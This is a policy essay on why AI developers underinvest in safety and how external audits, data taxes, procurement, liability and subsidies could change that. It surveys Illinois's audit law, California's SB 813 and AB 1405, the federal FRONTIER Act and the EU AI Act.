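# Changing the incentives of AI developers: funded external audits, taxes on accumulated data, and procurement and liability tied to reliability

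## Why AI developers gain more from new capabilities than from safety

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Those whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They win customers and investment mainly by offering models that can do more than the previous ones. Safety work (testing, safeguards and research that make harmful failures less likely) takes time and money, and much of its benefit goes to people who never pay the developers. Governments could address this mismatch with tools such as external audits (examinations by an outside organisation), taxes on the data that developers accumulate, government purchasing that pays for demonstrated reliability, and liability rules that make a developer's exposure to lawsuits depend on how reliable its systems are.

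### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity, such as the smoke from a factory, that falls on people outside the activity and is not reflected in its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, where the victim bears the psychological and social harm. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, as many harms from AI are.

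Safety research also produces a positive externality. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this research consists mostly of ideas, which spread easily to rivals, so the company that paid for a discovery gets only part of its value.

The standard remedy for a harmful externality is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. It charges the payer for the cost that its activity imposes on others. Setting the tax requires estimating that cost, but there is no record on which to base an estimate for a kind of accident that has never happened.

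### A small model of safety spending

Suppose a firm is about to release a system that might cause one large accident. It spends s, in millions of dollars, on safety. The probability of the accident is p0·exp(−ks), where p0 is the probability with no safety spending and k measures how well the money works. The accident would do damage L, and the firm would bear a share b of it, through court judgments, lost customers or anything else that reaches its accounts. The firm therefore minimises

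s + b·L·p0·exp(−ks).

It keeps spending until the last dollar lowers its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens at

s = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·b·L),

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

This example uses invented figures: p0 = 1%, L = $100 billion and k = 0.02. At that value of k, roughly every $35 million of safety spending halves the risk.

| Share of the loss the firm bears (b) | Safety spending | Remaining accident probability | Expected loss to everyone | Part of it the firm bears |
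|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.1 | $35 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $50 million |
| 0.05 | zero | 1% | $1,000 million | $50 million |

The firm's expected loss, shown in the last column, is the same in all three situations, although the danger to everyone else differs enormously. A manager who watches only the company's exposure would see nothing wrong in the bottom row.

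Each doubling of b adds $35 million of spending, but the resulting drop in expected loss gets smaller as b rises. Going from 0.05 to 0.1 removes $500 million of expected loss, while going from 0.5 to 1 removes only $50 million. A policy that makes a nearly unaccountable firm slightly more accountable therefore reduces expected loss far more than one that makes a mostly accountable firm fully accountable.

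A corrective tax would equal the expected loss that falls on others, (1 − b)·L·p0·exp(−ks). A firm with b = 0.1 would owe $900 million if it spent nothing on safety and $45 million if it spent $150 million, so it would spend the $150 million. The tax works only because it falls as the risk falls. A flat charge of any size would not change the firm's safety spending. The formula also requires values for p0 and k, which nobody knows for a real frontier system.

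### Why a developer's share of the loss can be small

Part of the answer is that victims who cannot trace a harm to a developer cannot sue it. Another part is that companies can go bankrupt. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. If courts can collect at most $5 billion from a firm whose system does $100 billion of damage, b cannot exceed 0.05 however strict the law is, and in the example above the firm spends nothing. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

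For AI, Trout asked which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many smaller start-ups could not, since their main assets are algorithms and staff, and staff can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their survival would depend on whether investors stayed. Those judgments rest on finances from the first half of 2025 and are now dated. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending doesn't measure the assets a court could seize, but a company that can raise such sums is probably harder to bankrupt than it was in 2025.

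Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that bankruptcy is not the main distortion of incentives at the largest developers, contrary to the usual case for compulsory insurance. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, which suggests that other pressures matter more.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

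One of those pressures arises because customers cannot fully observe how safe a model is. If two models look equally safe, they sell at the same price, and the developer that spent more on safety earns nothing for it. Trout's review of the economics of product safety finds that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the producer's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

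How easily buyers can detect a model's faults depends on the buyer and the fault. Published benchmarks and user reviews give consumers a fair idea of how often a chatbot invents facts. A bank or hospital that wants to build a model into its operations has more trouble judging the risks, because the system is complex, was trained on undisclosed data, and changes every few months. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to adoption by large companies. But buyers who hold back for lack of information might pay for a credible assessment. Reputation only partly makes up for the missing information. Customers often judge the industry as a whole, so a careless developer can benefit from the good name of careful ones.

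### The race to release first

Safety work also takes time, and in a fast-moving market time may cost more than the work itself. A developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The small model can take this in. If every dollar of safety spending also costs the firm c dollars in lost sales, the formula becomes

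s = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·b·L/(1 + c)).

With c = 1, the firm that bears the whole loss cuts its spending from $150 million to $115 million, and the firm that bears a tenth of the loss cuts its from $35 million to zero.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a fuller model of the race. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. Under a common rule binding all the labs, a month of delay would be worth accepting if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to compensate for receiving profits a month later. Racing labs accept the delay only if it cuts the hazard by 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab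 counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 7.5 because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize. The racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule.

Gan took the 18 months, and the 75% chance of catastrophe that goes with them, from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The large role of the prize partly reflects that choice. It also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. Even so, a lab that ignores most of the harm and also competes for a prize goes much faster than it would with either motive alone.

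In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% makes the labs race harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In this model, it therefore lowers risk at best through extra safety effort, without slowing the race. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

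### What customers, reputation and law already reward

Developers still have reasons to make safe products. A model that invents facts is a worse product, and a company that solved the problem would take business from its competitors. Trout expects fierce competition to make developers invest considerably in reducing such faults, which are frequent and hurt paying customers. Sellers already take on some of the risk to close a sale. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have offered business customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses. Ordinary law also applies to companies that deploy AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

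To reflect this, the model should give b a different value for each kind of accident. It may be close to 1 for a frequent fault that annoys customers and close to zero for a rare catastrophe that harms third parties, so the same company can rationally spend heavily on preventing the first and hardly anything on preventing the second.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October, works out how far the market's own reward for safety goes along a supply chain. One provider sells a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service; if it gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each agency then bargains with the provider over an access fee, adds safety training of its own and chooses how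 much to produce. An agency's cost per unit of output is

a + d/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has, and k is the amount the agency has. This k is different from the one above. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, d is the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the agency's business less well.

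Competition raises the agencies' safety spending because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Part of this gain is only a transfer within the industry, but the agency counts all of it. With m firms whose products are similar to degree γ (0 for unrelated products, 1 for identical ones), each firm values a cut in its own costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as highly as the industry would. For three firms and γ = 0.5, that is two-thirds more. But each new firm also reduces the others' profits and therefore their return on safety, so total investment can fall as firms enter a small market. It rises again once there are so many firms that the provider's training serves a large number of customers at once.

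The provider itself may spend too little on safety training, because it pays the full cost but recovers through fees only part of what the training is worth to its customers. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only lesser errors that more training data can reduce. The result therefore supports the optimists only on those lesser errors, where Trout already agreed with them.

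### What developers spend on safety

Epoch AI observes that AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. Anthropic made an exception in September 2026, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow how developers allocate computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

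If that week was typical, safety computing cost Anthropic at most $600 million in the third quarter. That is 6% of its entire computing and infrastructure bill, and research accounts for only part of the bill. However, the share of computing is a poor guide to total effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported this caution from Anthropic in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

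Other measures are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications. A commenter on its forum version pointed out that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so a count of papers probably overstates safety's share of their research.

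Even a precise figure would not settle whether developers spend too little, because that depends on what further spending would achieve, which is again the unknown k. The closest thing to evidence on this is opinion. Trout cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which shows that law can influence them. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

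### Which term each policy changes

Liability raises b, up to the limit of what the firm can pay. Government purchasing adds revenue that depends on s. If each dollar of safety spending brings back 50 cents in contracts, safety costs the firm half as much, and the firm with b = 0.1 spends $69 million instead of $35 million. The firm with b = 0.05, which had spent nothing, spends $35 million.

An audit can change the terms in the formula only indirectly, by showing buyers, courts and insurers s, or better still the risk that s is supposed to reduce, so that they can respond to it. This works only if the auditor reports honestly, which depends partly on who pays for the audit.

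A tax on data is the least direct of the four measures. It makes scale more expensive, and a smaller system may do less damage when it fails. Suppose the tax leads a firm with b = 0.1 to build a system that could do $50 billion of damage instead of $100 billion. The firm now has less to lose, so it cuts its safety spending from $35 million to zero, and the expected loss to everyone stays at $500 million. The tax does lower expected harm if the firm was already spending nothing on safety. It also does so if bankruptcy limits b, because the firm's assets then cover a larger share of the smaller loss. The exact cancellation depends on this formula, but the tendency to spend less on safety when less is at stake is more general.

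Tsoy compares audits, fines and subsidies in the supply-chain model. Audits enforce a minimum level of safety, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. A minimum below what firms already choose changes nothing. A higher one increases safety investment but also costs, and if it is too strict, the agencies may give up using AI or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also raise safety spending but reduce profits, so they too may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the government has to fund them. The right recipient depends on whether the agencies still do some safety training of their own. If they do, only a subsidy to them raises total safety spending, and once they have stopped, only a subsidy to the provider does.

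In the same model, if a legislature moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, nobody's safety spending changes, because the provider adds the cost to its fees. New liability can increase safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents the liability covers.

Subsidies become riskier when developers are racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster deprives everyone of the prize. The effect of cheaper computing depends heavily on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a firm doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), where α and β describe how well safety and performance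 respond to computing. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, the odds fall by about 30%. Cheaper computing then makes a disaster more likely, and more expensive computing makes it less likely. If θ is below 1 instead, the reverse holds. A data tax would have the same effect as more expensive computing if data behaves as computing does in the model, but Jensen and colleagues did not test this.

In their model, Jensen and colleagues then halved the price of computing for one of two firms. When safety gets much harder with performance (high θ), helping the stronger firm does less damage than helping the weaker one, because a firm with a comfortable lead is under less pressure to cut corners. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. When θ is low and each firm carries its own risk of causing a disaster, helping the leader is the worse choice, because the laggard skimps on safety to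 keep up. Backing the firm that fears a disaster most is not reliably wise either, because its rival may respond by taking more risks. Only an enormous subsidy to a single firm worked reliably, because it left the others no hope of winning the race. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they haven't been proven to hold in general. A government that wanted to pay developers for safety would first need some idea of θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems.

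## External audits: what is examined and what the law requires

The familiar model for external audits of AI developers is the financial audit, in which investors rely on an accounting firm to inspect a company's books because they can't do it themselves. The proposal to audit AI goes back to 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors, recommended a task force to study how third parties could audit AI systems and how to fund the work. Six years later, Illinois has made yearly audits compulsory for the largest developers, starting in 2028, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally.

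Brundage also led a much more detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for outside experts with deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that publishing more information cannot replace these audits, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

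### Testing a model and auditing a company

Outsiders already test models before release. A developer gives a specialist group access, and the group tries, for instance, to make the model help with a cyberattack. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, testers may check the developer's safety conclusions using a different method, or they may provide specialised tests and staff that the developer is short of. Testers in this second role are more like contractors than auditors, because they are mostly not checking the developer's claims.

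A test measures one model at one time. An audit also examines the company around the model: whether staff ran the tests they had promised, who read the results, who had the authority to delay a release, and how hard it would be to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to the public, and a good score on a test of the public version is little evidence about that danger. Tests are still necessary, because a company can follow excellent procedures and release a model with a fault that nobody knew to look for.

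California's legislature changed the definition of an audit while drafting SB 813, its law on AI auditors. According to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version defined an audit as an assessment of whether a system or model meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the final version, an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This kind of audit is easier to carry out because the auditor no longer needs a minimum standard for the model itself, but the public learns less from it about whether the model is safe.

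### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical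 advice.

The auditor then needs criteria, which can come from regulation, industry practice or the company's own policies. Specifically worded criteria are easier to check. If a company promises that a named executive will review the risk assessment before every release, the auditor can look for a dated record of each review. If the company promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has almost nothing to check.

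For auditor access, Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Illinois law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under that law. To protect secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

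Auditors usually cannot check everything, so they work from samples. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped the required review in four of them. An auditor who examines 10 decisions at random has a 30% chance of seeing none of the four. Examining 20 cuts that chance to about 5%. These odds don't apply if the company chooses which files to show, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to change the scope when problems emerge.

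In Illinois, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and set out the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. California's AB 1405, a companion to SB 813, also requires the auditor to list anything within the scope that went unassessed and any material gaps in the evidence or access, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This list lets readers see whether an audit that reports no problems was complete.

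An Illinois developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy permits. The law also gives the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A clause on public records allows for the possibility that they will receive an unredacted copy, but the law doesn't clearly entitle them to one.

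A bad report triggers no automatic penalty in Illinois. The attorney general would have to sue, and a court could impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. $3 million would cover about 40 minutes of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

Publication may therefore matter more than the fine. Suppose that following its own framework costs a developer C a year, that an auditor detects non-compliance with probability q, that the fine is F, and that a published finding loses the company R in contracts. The developer saves money by complying only if

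q·(F + R) > C.

With invented values of C = $35 million, q = 0.5 and F = $1 million, the lost contracts would have to be worth more than $69 million. A fine this small makes almost no difference, so the pressure has to come from customers, insurers and courts that act on the report, and from a company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much the auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the organisation.

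AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. For the companies closest to the state of the art, the near-term goal is AAL-2, which requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but would need ways to check the company's evidence that don't depend on its honesty.

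Most outside assessments fall short even of the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues report that they use public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. An Illinois audit doesn't match any one level on the scale. Like an AAL-2 audit, it covers governance and confidential documents, but only for catastrophic risks, and the law does not specify how far the auditor must verify what the company hands over.

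Audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models, the software around them and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. A yearly audit covers only the periodic examination. If a developer releases a model every three months, the latest yearly report may predate its three newest models.

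*Frontier AI Auditing* ends with eight recommendations. Two concern the quality of audits. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public analysis of how good the audits are, and policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. To increase the supply of auditors, the paper recommends a multi-tier accreditation programme and legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research. To increase demand, governments would settle what insurance policies cover and require audits of AI systems they buy. The last two recommendations are to invest in auditing methods and to run early trials of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at the leading companies.

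Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, and two work for a company that insures AI, so the group has some interest in a larger market for audits. This makes their admission that the two upper levels are out of reach more credible.

### What the law requires

American law has changed quickly since that paper appeared in January 2026, but most of the new measures govern auditors or prepare for later rules. Only Illinois has ordered regular audits of frontier developers.

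| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Who carries it out | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers, every year | A third party that the developer hires | January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody; audits are voluntary | Verifiers that the state may designate | State criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None for developers |
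| California, AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register | Registered auditors | January 1, 2029 | For auditors, removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody | Not yet decided | A study, with a possible bill in 2027 | None |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers, every year | A hired auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest | Within a year of enactment | None while it remains a bill |
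| European Union, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that the Commission chooses to evaluate | The Commission or experts it appoints | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, making the state the first to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer as a company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that crosses these thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that trains more efficiently could build a very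 capable model below the computing threshold, and neither the framework nor the audit would have to cover it.

The compulsory audit covers one section of the law. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model before or at release, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about any of this. The audit does not cover the duties to report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Members of the public cannot sue over violations. From January 1, 2027, a year before audits begin, large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and pay a share of the state's administrative costs.

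Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires such an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 had passed its last votes 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows.

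SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedure for withdrawing it. The first verifiers may be designated after that date, since the deadline applies only to the rules. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law explicitly does not require companies to hire a verifier or undergo an audit in order to develop or deploy AI in California. Liability law determines how much a voluntary audit counts in court.

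From January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone to join a public registry before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow rules on independence, keep their evidence for ten years and not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The state's frontier AI law doesn't require audits, so the registry will be of limited use unless other California laws do.

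The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, includes Virginia as the third state in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026). Including Virginia is generous, because HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law. If that goes to plan, legislators will have a bill to consider in early 2027.

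### The federal bill and OpenAI's support

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) in the House on July 23, 2026. Its five co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The sponsors want uniform national rules that prevent a patchwork of state laws and vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

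The bill would separate two questions that Illinois law largely treats together. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, a federally licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor would then certify whether each large developer, including those below the top tier, follows its framework. Without the check on adequacy, a company could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

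According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the audits would be annual and would start within a year of enactment or 90 days after a developer qualifies, and a summary and a redacted report would be published within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

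On September 15, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) calls this the company's first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI had already welcomed state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described as steps toward a common baseline. The position fits a company's commercial interest as well as its stated concern for safety, because one national rule costs less to follow than several state rules, and a delay hurts a company less when its competitors are delayed too.

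Support has not yet produced a law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. If a version passes, Illinois can accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own, provided that the federal law requires audits at least as strict.

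### The European Union's panel of experts

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the European Commission and can alert it to a general-purpose model they suspect poses a systemic risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The EU has no yearly audit of frontier developers, however, so a developer that never attracts the Commission's attention may never face an evaluation.

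For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $300 million, a hundred times what Illinois can seek for a repeat violation. The Commission chooses the experts, so the developer cannot pick lenient ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create for society and undergo regular independent audits. The EU's AI Act separately requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems. A Vietnamese law requires audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before deployment. Cooley cites all three laws as evidence that the Illinois rule is less unusual than it looks.

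### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

Opponents of AB 1405 argued that California was regulating a profession that doesn't exist yet. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators the bill's registry of auditors was "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. In this view, listing auditors without such standards would lead to questionable audits and breed distrust. A California Assembly analysis records that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, was also concerned that the field is still developing and that audits are expensive.

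The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards exist. It also requires them to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm knows how to gather evidence and document a conclusion but may have few such specialists, while a research group that tests models may have the specialists but little auditing experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such organisations subcontract or form consortia.

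Supporters reply that professions develop because someone requires their services. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the California committee that the registry was a good first step and compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. The Illinois start date allows almost 18 months to prepare. The European think tank interface proposed that the EU and its member states use grants, competitions and other funding to develop enough assessors to meet demand.

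The timetable weakens the reply. California's criteria for verifiers are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to plan their work without them. The California registry also does not test competence. Registrants submit contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any accreditations and a written procedure, and the state disclaims any endorsement. Bennett's objection is therefore strong against the registry alone but weaker against the two California laws together, since designation under SB 813 does depend on expertise. A profession with only a handful of competent firms could still audit the few companies that meet the Illinois thresholds, but not every company that uses AI for important decisions.

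### Immature criteria

Even a competent auditor needs sound tests and standards to measure against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI assessment as an open problem. It is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to, nobody can fully predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Transparency Coalition names only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023.

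Auditors could start with what they can already check. Even without a perfect test, they can establish whether a company tested a model before release, recorded the result and gave it to the person responsible. Such audits would be useful because the Future of Life Institute found that some developers' frameworks lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. If an auditor has to report that a promise is too vague to check, the company has a reason to write a more specific one.

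But Illinois does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's commitments are adequate. Its law requires a framework that describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set any thresholds itself. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore get a better report than a rival that set strict ones and missed one of them. In the worst case, the law would reward developers for making vague commitments. The FRONTIER Act's check on adequacy is meant to prevent this, but licensed verifiers would have to make the hard scientific judgement, and they would face all the difficulties that the Center for Democracy and Technology describes.

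### Access and records

An auditor can also fail because the company controls the evidence. Illinois law gives auditors a right to "reasonably necessary" materials, which could lead to disputes about what is necessary, and it sets no rule for resolving them. Its description of materials fits documents better than hands-on work with a model's internals. Restrictions on notes and copying protect secrets, which matters because the theft of a frontier model would be a serious safety failure. But they also make it harder for an auditor to check a calculation later or show that a finding was right.

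Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A developer could let a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use an AI system to analyse information that no outsider may read. Existing practice makes the objection less serious for documents. Using AI for this is less proven, and the auditor would also need reason to trust the AI system.

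In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that access cannot make up for missing records. If a company does not record a decision when it makes it, an auditor who arrives months later has only recollections and explanations written afterwards. Germer considers the FRONTIER Act a meaningful advance but argues that, without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but its audit provisions also set no general rule for recording the safety decisions that auditors will later examine. Companies may record these decisions anyway, because an auditor can report a missing record as a weakness in internal controls. Cooley already advises its clients to keep consistent records of evaluations, risk assessments and responses to incidents.

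### Audits as cover

An audit could leave the public worse off if it lends credibility to a careless company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

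Part of this warning applies to Illinois, whose law covers only catastrophes. A developer could therefore pass its audit even if its chatbot regularly harmed vulnerable users, and customers might take the result as a judgment of the whole product. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the audit's scope and assurance level prominently. Doing so would reduce the confusion, but probably not among people who see only a headline or an advertisement.

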